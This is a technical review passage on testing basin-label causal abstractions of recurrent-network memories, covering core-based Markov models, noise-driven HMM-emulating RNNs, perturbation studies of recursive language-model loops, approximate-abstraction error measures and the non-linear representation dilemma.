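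They tested the method on a particle in a potential with two deep wells, at −1 and 9, and four shallow ones between them. The slowest relaxation takes about 276 time units. They defined cores only for the deep wells and varied how far each core extended from the bottom of its well towards the other deep well.

The raw switching rates depended strongly on core size. If a core is too small, trajectories can enter its well and leave without touching the core, so those visits are missed. If it is too large, false crossings are counted again. Schütte and colleagues correct for this by measuring the fraction of time with label i that the system spends on its way to core j. With the correction, the estimate of the relaxation rate was very accurate for core edges from 0.25 on the far side of the minimum to 0.5 on the near side. A conventional model that divided the whole space into six sets was as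 accurate only when transitions were counted over about 100 time units.

Two of their checks would suit recurrent networks. The first is to vary the core size and see whether the corrected rates change. The second is to plot how long the label keeps each value. If the label is a complete state, these times should follow an exponential distribution, as they nearly did in the test. A third check, the Chapman–Kolmogorov test, compares different time intervals. If the toy memory has the same value after 100 time units with probability 0.87, it should have the same value after 200 with probability 0.87² + 0.13² = 0.77. A different result would mean that the label leaves out something that affects later switches. *Optimized Markov State Models for Metastable Systems* (2016) automates the choice of cores by selecting, from many candidates, the set that minimises an index of how far the label departs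 from this memoryless behaviour.

The last-core label depends on the network's history as well as its present state, which is a drawback for causal models. Two runs at x = 0.1 have different labels if they last hit different cores. If an experimenter moves the state from −1 to 0.1, the label stays at −1 until the state hits the other core, but the committor rises at once to about two in three. The last-core label works well for classifying states in a recording, but to predict the effect of an intervention, one should either set the state inside a core or use the committor.

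Schütte and colleagues show that the two descriptions match on average in systems where every path occurs as often as its reverse. Among all visits to a given state, the share that came from core i equals the chance of going to core i next. There is no reason to expect this symmetry in trained networks.

### Discrete states that need noise

In the toy system, noise only damages the memory. But *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* describes networks whose discrete states disappear without noise.

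A hidden Markov model jumps at random between a few hidden states, each of which emits symbols with its own probabilities. In the simplest one used for training, the hidden state changes with probability 0.05 at each step. One state emits the first symbol 99% of the time, and the other emits the third symbol 99% of the time. The researchers trained networks to produce sequences with the same statistics and gave them new random numbers as input at every step. The main analysis uses networks with 150 units and 100 noisy inputs.

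With the input off, every random starting state led to the same fixed point, not to a separate stable point for each hidden state as one might expect, so the basin label had only one value. With the noise on, the state moved in one direction around a closed orbit, slowing in regions where one symbol was more likely than the others. More variable noise made the orbit larger.

To map this structure, the researchers started short noisy runs from many places and counted the steps until the most likely symbol changed:

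| Region | Average steps until the symbol changes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | More than 8 | Almost all directions contract, and noise decides when the state leaves |
| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 | A few directions are unstable |
| Transition | Fewer than 2 | The state moves almost deterministically to the next cluster |

They also repeated runs from the same state with different noise. Runs that started in a cluster spread out, with some leaving and others staying, while runs that started in a transition remained close together. Once a run is past the kick-zone, its destination is practically settled, as it is where a committor is close to 0 or 1.

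In the two-state network, a group of three "kick neurons" triggers the moves in each direction. These neurons are silent in the clusters and close to their firing threshold in the kick-zones. Two larger populations accumulate noise and drive the kick neurons. Silencing the kick neurons, or cutting off the noise that reaches them through these populations, trapped the network in its current cluster. Doubling either one made the network overshoot the next cluster. Interfering with neurons outside these populations did not stop the switching.

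These interventions are good evidence for the switching mechanism. They don't establish that the cluster is a complete state, because the chance of switching might also depend on how far the network has drifted towards the exit. In a hidden Markov model, the chance of leaving a given state is the same at every step. The researchers describe the network's alternation as quasi-periodic, which suggests that the time since the last switch may matter. They matched the overall sequences, the frequencies of symbols and the transitions between successive symbols, but the distribution of times spent in each cluster would test more directly whether the time since the last switch matters.

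A hidden state does not always get its own slow region. When the target was a chain with more hidden states, the networks kept the same slow regions and produced the intermediate symbol probabilities by aligning their readout with the orbit, so counting slow regions would give too few hidden states. For targets with fully connected or circular transitions, the networks combined several orbits of the same kind.

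### Temporary and lasting escapes in language-model loops

Escape is harder to define when the basins and the noise-free dynamics are unknown. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) studied language models, mostly OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, that repeatedly receive their own output. Kaplanski inserted text at a set step in a 30-step loop and measured whether the loop changed course. The "basins" are clusters of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the recent text. These clusters describe where the loop goes but don't establish that the model has attractors.

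In the main experiments, each output joined a growing transcript, and the inserted text came from a late stage of another loop of the same kind. About 40 tokens, or two sentences, were enough for half the loops to finish in a different cluster from an undisturbed twin. With larger doses the share levelled off near 67%. But two undisturbed twins already finished in different clusters 35% of the time, because the model samples its words at random. The largest effect above this floor was 32 percentage points. (The paper's formal definition compares a loop's end with its own cluster before the insertion, for which the twin comparison would be the wrong baseline.)

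Kaplanski separates temporary from lasting movement with two stricter measures. Both require the loop to jump to another cluster when the text arrives. "Retained source-basin escape" also requires the loop to end outside its original cluster. "Destination-coherent persistence" requires it to end in the cluster it jumped to.

The results depended strongly on how much text the loop kept. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, the inserted text was gone after 10 to 15 steps. With 400 inserted tokens, 36% of these loops finished outside their original cluster, and about 16% finished in the cluster they had jumped to. When the loop kept the full transcript, half the loops left their original cluster and stayed out until step 30 with about 400 inserted tokens, and 75–80% did so with 1,500.

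The stricter measure reached 51% at 1,500 tokens, fell to 32% at 2,000 and recovered to 41% at 3,000. Replacing the mixture of inserted texts with repeated copies of one text left the dip almost unchanged. About half of the dip arose because Kaplanski recorded the destination just after the insertion, when the text was still mostly the inserted passage rather than the model's own continuation. Running the loops for another 50 steps raised the figures to 53%, 46% and 46% and shrank the dip by 73%, to a size that chance could explain. Measuring only at step 30 would have suggested a difference between basins that the longer runs don't support.

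Loops that replace their whole text at each step appeared extremely easy to redirect, mainly because the inserted passage became the next state. When the model could read the passage but its own reply became the next state, only 12–32% of loops switched. Similarly, when an experimenter overwrites a flip-flop's state, finding the new value immediately afterwards does not show whether the network will keep it.

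The language-model clusters have no gaps between them, so some of the 35% disagreement between twins could come from loops that stay close to a border. Leaving a gap between cores, as the chemists did, would show how much of the disagreement comes from such loops. The lasting-escape measures also use only two moments, so a loop that returned home and left again between them would count as having stayed away.

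## Building and testing an abstraction near basin boundaries

A model built on basin labels can fail when a state is close to a boundary or when a pulse arrives before the network has settled. There are several ways to repair such a model, and each involves a tradeoff.

### Five repairs compared on one kick

In this example, the toy flip-flop's states are spread evenly between −1 and +1, and each receives a single kick of +0.8 followed by a long silence. The high-level model predicts that the kick leaves the label unchanged, which is true of a network at rest. The prediction is wrong for every state between −0.8 and 0, or 40% of the total. The table compares this model with five repaired versions.

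| High-level model | States with a definite prediction | Share of those predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain basin label | 100% | 60% |
| No label within 0.8 of the boundary | 20% | 100% |
| No kicks allowed in the first 3 time units | 100% | 97% |
| "Undecided" within 0.8 of the boundary | 20% | 100% |
| Continuous position added to the label | 100% | 100% |
| Label −1 flips with probability 0.8 | 50% | 100% |

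Leaving the map undefined near the boundary makes the model exact, but the model then doesn't apply to most states. Some runs that pass through the gap also still count against it. A state at −0.9 has a label, but the kick moves it to −0.1, where it has no label until it has recovered for 2.59 time units. In the framework of Geiger and colleagues, a result outside the map's domain gets an extra value. The high-level model never produces that value, so reading the result before the state has recovered counts as a failure.

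Restricting the interventions lets every state keep a label. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, include the list of allowed interventions in the definition of a causal model. Some interventions have no clear high-level meaning, such as changing a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume constant. A kick that comes too early does have a clear meaning, but the model predicts its effect incorrectly. Excluding it therefore narrows what the model explains, and users need to know that limit.

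An "undecided" value lets the model keep running, which a missing label does not, though the two look equivalent in the table. The update rule then returns a set of possible values, so after a silence "undecided" becomes "−1 or +1". A later kick of +1.5 takes every undecided state past zero, and the model can then predict +1 with certainty. Splitting the basin of −1 into a deep part and a shallow part at −0.8 would predict the effect of the first kick correctly, but it would also create a new boundary there, and shallow states become deep after different delays.

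Adding a continuous variable removes all the errors in the toy system, because that variable, position, is the whole state and the model no longer simplifies anything. In a larger network, the Koopman function ψ from the section on separatrices compresses the state into one number that grows predictably during silences, but ψ alone may not determine the effect of a pulse. In the two-variable system whose separatrix is the parabola x = y², ψ depends only on v = x − y². The states (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 1) both have v = 0.5. A kick of +0.5 along y changes v to 0.25 for the first state and −0.75 for the second, so only the second changes basin. A single distance variable is enough only if its current value determines how much each pulse changes it.

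Probabilistic transitions suit noisy networks, where the committor gives the probabilities. Without noise, the right probability depends on which states the network is kicked from. The 0.8 in the table is correct for states spread evenly between −1 and 0, but for a network at rest at −1 the true frequency is zero.

### Approximate abstraction

The plain basin label may still be a useful model if its errors are rare enough. Beckers and colleagues replace the yes-or-no definition of causal abstraction with a measure of error. They begin with a distance between high-level states, which could be 0 if two labels agree and 1 if they don't. For a low-level model L and a high-level model H, the error is

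d(L, H) = max over i and u of distance( τ(L run under i in u), H run under ω(i) in u )

where i is an allowed intervention and u is a context, meaning a setting of the external inputs. (H needs its own version of each context, and the definition uses whichever translation gives the smallest error.) H is an α-approximate abstraction if this error is at most α. With α = 0, the definition reduces to exact abstraction. Beckers and colleagues assume finitely many variables and values, so for a continuous state the maximum becomes a least upper bound.

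They also define averaged versions. One averages over contexts but still takes the worst intervention. Another also averages over the low-level interventions that a high-level intervention can stand for, weighting each by its probability. Their example is setting a room to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could technically do this, but a heater with a fan almost never produces that state, so it should carry almost no weight.

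Beckers and colleagues say that the point of an abstraction is often to exclude "rare low-level boundary cases", as the ideal gas law does by covering only gases in equilibrium. They mean unusual cases in general, but states near a separatrix fit the description well. This justifies ignoring those states only if they are rare, which depends on who chooses the states.

### Worst-case and average error

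Suppose small disturbances of +0.01 sometimes reach the toy flip-flop, and the high-level model ignores them. Each one flips the label of any state between −0.01 and 0. With a distance of 1 for a wrong label, the worst-case error is 1, the maximum. Reducing the disturbance to 0.001, or to a billionth, leaves the worst-case error at 1. The average error depends on the states tested:

| How the experimenter chooses states | Wrong predictions | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
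|---|---|---|
| Snapshots of a long noisy run (D = 0.05) | 0.008% | 37,000 |
| Evenly between −1 and +1 | 0.5% | 600 |
| Evenly within 0.02 of the boundary | 25% | 11 |

In all three cases the disturbance arrives with the noise switched off, so the only difference is where the states come from.

The worst-case error can be the same for a model that fails on a thin strip as for one that fails everywhere. The average error separates the two, but it may be low only because the experimenter stayed away from the boundary. Geiger and colleagues therefore leave open the distance, the probability of each intervention and the summary statistic in their general measure. In one of their examples, a high-level model adds whole numbers after rounding them down to multiples of ten. Its answer is 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, so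 the average error is 4.5 and the worst is 10.

For a flip-flop, it makes sense to report at least two averages, one over the states that occur in ordinary runs and one over states close to the boundary. The first estimates how often the model will be wrong in use, and the second shows how it fails.

### Testing the error measures themselves

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty error measures on ten simulated systems whose correct high-level description was already known. The systems included a gas of interacting particles, a population of predators and prey, and the MOS 6502 processor. For each system, they wrote a correct high-level model and some deliberately wrong ones, then checked whether the measures distinguished the correct model from the others. In one system, the abstraction map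 uses a threshold to convert transistor voltages into logical zeros and ones, much as the toy's basin label converts positions into signs.

Measures that compared only outputs, statistics or representations were unreliable. The most successful measure was the researchers' own Causal Abstraction Error. They calculate it by drawing interventions at random, carrying out each one in both models and averaging the differences between the results. Some of the interventions also disturb variables that the high-level model leaves out. Around 30 interventions were enough to detect a wrong model in most systems.

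Six smaller experiments show which errors the other measures miss. In one, the high-level model ignored two variables that could change the output only when they differed from each other. Measures that never disturbed these variables missed the error. In another, a wrong model tripled a number that the system doubled, then cancelled the mistake in the next step. Interchange intervention accuracy missed this error because it measures only how often the two models give the same output after an interchange intervention. It detected two of the six errors, while the Causal Abstraction Error detected all six. Someone testing a flip-flop should therefore compare the predicted memory with the basin label after every pulse, not just at the end of the run.

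The study also found that random sampling can raise the error near boundaries even when the high-level model is correct. In a noisy model of gene regulation, some randomly drawn low-level states fell near the thresholds of the abstraction map, and noise pushed the results across. Choosing a high-level value first and then a state that matched it kept the samples away from the thresholds and lowered the error. If a network is noisy, a high error near a boundary is therefore weak evidence against a basin model. A low error is also weak evidence for the model when it comes from states deep inside the basins.

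Méloux and colleagues measured how many tests it takes to find a rare error. They used transformers constructed to rank the items in a list, and a wrong model that failed only when the first item was the smallest. The number of tests needed depended on how rare the error was, not on how complex the network was. It grew in proportion to the length of the list, as expected if an error on a fraction p of inputs takes about 1/p tests to find.

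### Different models for different inputs

If 70% of interchange interventions succeed, the high-level model might be mostly right, or it might be a misleading description that often happens to give the right answer. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) addresses this ambiguity by using several high-level models, each only on the inputs where it works.

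They trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Halfway through the network, no single account of the calculation fitted well. The network seemed to have added the first two numbers for some inputs but not for others. Their method assigns inputs to models as follows:

1. For each candidate model, run interchange interventions between every pair of inputs and record which ones succeed.
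2. Rank the inputs by how often their interventions succeed.
3. Add inputs to the model's set in that order, for as long as the average success rate stays above a chosen threshold.
4. Keep the model with the largest set, remove its inputs and repeat with the rest.
5. Give any leftover inputs to a trivial model that makes no claim about intermediate steps.

With this method, a stricter threshold makes the combined model more accurate but leaves more inputs unexplained. A second task involved logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". When every intervention had to succeed, single models covered at most about half of the 64 inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another covered 88%. When Pîslar and colleagues required only 80% success, single models covered all 64 inputs.

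Experimenters could use a plain basin model for a flip-flop when kicks of 0.8 are at least 3.02 time units apart, and a model that includes position when they are closer together. This threshold comes from the recovery time, not from the test results. If experimenters instead choose the inputs based on which tests succeeded, some of those tests will have succeeded by luck, so they should measure the final accuracy on fresh runs.

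### The non-linear representation dilemma

All of these tests take the abstraction map as given. If the map itself is flexible enough, a test can succeed without revealing anything about the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves an extreme version of this claim. Before each intervention, an invertible function converts the activations of a layer into new variables, and some of these stand for the variables of the algorithm. The experimenter changes them, converts everything back and lets the network continue. The theorem states that for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions, there is a conversion that makes every interchange intervention succeed:

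1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some pattern of activations in that layer produces that output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the variables of the algorithm, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answers on the task.

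The proof works because each layer contains a complete record of the input. Like a lookup table for the whole experiment, a sufficiently complicated conversion can use that record to compute the output the algorithm would give and set activations that produce it.

In practice, the conversions don't have to be infinitely complicated. The researchers trained them for a task in which a language model must complete a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With a flexible non-linear conversion, the interventions succeeded 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear conversions followed the network's real ability more closely as training progressed. A linear conversion may miss information that the network uses, but an unrestricted one can find an algorithm that isn't there. Testing on new cases helps somewhat, since the non-linear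 conversion mostly failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences.

The theorem covers networks without loops, but a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can count as one, with each step as a layer. The second assumption is then doubtful. In the toy flip-flop, the distance between a state and its attractor shrinks as e^(−2t). After about 18 time units, two states that started in the same basin are indistinguishable in double precision, so a settled network has lost the complete record that the proof needs. Soon after a pulse, however, the state still contains traces of earlier inputs, which a flexible map could use.

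### Does a basin map escape the dilemma?

The natural reply is that the network's own dynamics determine the basin map, so there are no parameters to adjust if the map disagrees with the proposed algorithm.

A basin map can fail where a more flexible map would succeed. In Ghazizadeh and Ching's "indirect" networks, both digits have the same basin label, so a basin model of the memory fails. A flexible map could pass by decoding the digit from the transient.

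Even when the dynamics are fixed, the experimenter chooses the resting input, the size of the cores, the deadline and what each attractor stands for. One of Ceni and colleagues' trained networks had six stable points for a task with four memories. There are 1,560 ways to assign six points to four memories so that each memory gets at least one. Someone who tries them all and reports the best is fitting the map to the hypothesis. Assigning each point to the memory closest to its output, before any test, prevents this.

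A deeper weakness is that the map assigns labels by running the network. In the extreme case, a state's label could be defined as the output that the network will eventually give after all its remaining inputs. This label would never be wrong, but it would explain nothing, because finding it requires running the whole network. The basin label is found the same way, except that no more inputs arrive, so only its predictions about further pulses count as evidence.

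A basin map can also be as complicated as any map fitted to the algorithm. Basin boundaries may be folded or fractal, and in large networks researchers approximate them with deep networks such as Dabholkar and Barak's. These networks learn from the dynamics rather than the algorithm, so they aren't fitted to the desired answer, but the maps they learn can still be complicated. The dynamics also define ghosts, settling times and phases on a cycle, which are as natural a choice of variable as basins. A researcher who tries each in turn until one works is again fitting the abstraction to the algorithm.

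### A test protocol for a two-bit flip-flop

A good test should fix the map in advance, include later pulses and report where the errors occur. For example, the state machine for a two-bit flip-flop has the states (−1, −1), (−1, +1), (+1, −1) and (+1, +1).

1. **Find the attractors.** Search for stable points, rule out ghosts, and name each stable point by its output.
2. **Estimate the boundaries.** Record states from ordinary runs, find their basin labels, and use bisection or ψ to measure how far each state is from the boundary for each bit.
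3. **Vary the inputs.** Use pulses of different strengths at irregular times. In simulations of a system with two wells, *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) found that this variety made it easier to recover the dynamics.
4. **Swap states between runs.** Replace the whole state of a base run with the state of a source run. Include pairs with the same basin label as well as pairs with different ones.
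5. **Continue in two ways.** In half the tests, let the network settle before the next pulse. In the other half, send the pulse early.
6. **Compare.** Start the state machine from the label of the source state, apply the same later pulses, and check both bits after each one.

The swaps between states with the same label test the update rule directly, because they should not change any later label.

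We can work out the results for a network that consists of two separate toy flip-flops, x and y. Suppose x is at rest at −1, and an instantaneous positive pulse with a strength between 1 and 2 moves it to between 0 and +1. The experimenter copies this state into another run. Some time later, a disturbance of −0.3 hits x. The state machine ignores disturbances of this size, so it predicts that the bit stays at +1. If the pulse strengths are evenly spread, its accuracy is:

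| Distance from the boundary just after the pulse | Disturbance at once | After 1 time unit | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 57% | 84% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 to 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 98% as the delay grows, but this measure doesn't show where the errors occur. They are all near the boundary and fade as the state moves away from it. This pattern is expected if the basin label is right but incomplete. Errors scattered evenly across the table would suggest that the network stores its memory in some other way. Two randomly drawn states with the same label respond differently 42% of the time when the disturbance is immediate, but only 3% of the time when it comes after 3 time units.

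The distance has to be measured to the boundary for the bit under test. A state at (0.9, 0.05) is very close to the second bit's boundary but not the first's, so a disturbance to the first bit is harmless.

The abstraction can also fail when a state is too far from the boundary. If x is at rest at −1 and receives another negative pulse, of strength 1.2, it moves to −2.2. A positive pulse of the same strength should then set the bit to +1, but if it arrives within 0.48 time units of the negative pulse, x remains below zero and the bit stays at −1. The table also needs rows for unusually large distances.

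Each cell needs enough tests, because even if 300 tests produce no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. For noisy networks, one can run the swapped and unswapped versions with identical noise, so that only the swap can cause a difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* used this design in its tests of the kick neurons. One would then compare the frequency of each outcome with a predicted probability. Even perfect agreement has limited meaning, because high interchange accuracy supports a model on the pairs tested but doesn't establish an exact abstraction (*PLOT*, 2026).

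### Swapping only part of a state

To find where the network stores each bit, the experimenter has to replace only some of its activity, which can produce an activity pattern the network would never reach by itself.

Suppose the two-bit network has two units, and their activities are mixtures of the bits: p = x + y and q = x − y. The four memories are then at these points:

| Memory (x, y) | p | q |
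|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 |
| (+1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, +1) | 0 | −2 |

If we replace p in the base state (+1, +1) with its value from (+1, −1), p and q are both 0, so x and y are too. Each unit is often 0 by itself, but when both are 0 the network is exactly where all four basins meet. If we instead replace p in the base state (+1, −1) with its value from (−1, −1), p is −2 and q is 2, so x = 0 and y = −2. The network never has y = −2 at rest, and because x = 0 the state flows straight into the saddle at (0, −1).

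A trained network would land near such a point, not exactly on it. It would then settle late, and tiny details of the two states would determine which attractor it reached. The result would mostly reflect which side of a boundary the mixture fell on. But an experimenter who waits for the network to settle would see a normal final state, and the result would look like a valid answer about where the bit is stored.

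The problem here is the choice of units. A partial swap that replaces p + q, which equals 2x, and keeps p − q fixed changes the first bit without changing the second. In a network with curved boundaries, there may be no single direction that does this for every state.

Some partial interventions work. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studied a recurrent network that chooses actions and normally needs about 250 steps to converge on a solution. When the network started from a state it had previously converged to, it needed only about 50. It still needed about 50 when the researchers randomised all but the dimensions most closely related to the task, but about 250 when they randomised the task-related dimensions instead. This is good evidence that those dimensions carry the useful information, though it doesn't establish that the information is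 a basin label.

To catch bad mixtures, an experimenter can measure how far each swapped state is from the nearest state in ordinary runs and how long it takes to settle. The results should list unusually distant or slow states separately. Discarding them would make the model look better than it is, because the swaps most likely to reveal a wrong account of where a bit is stored often produce unusual states. But if they are grouped with the rest, failures on states the network never visits will count against the model.
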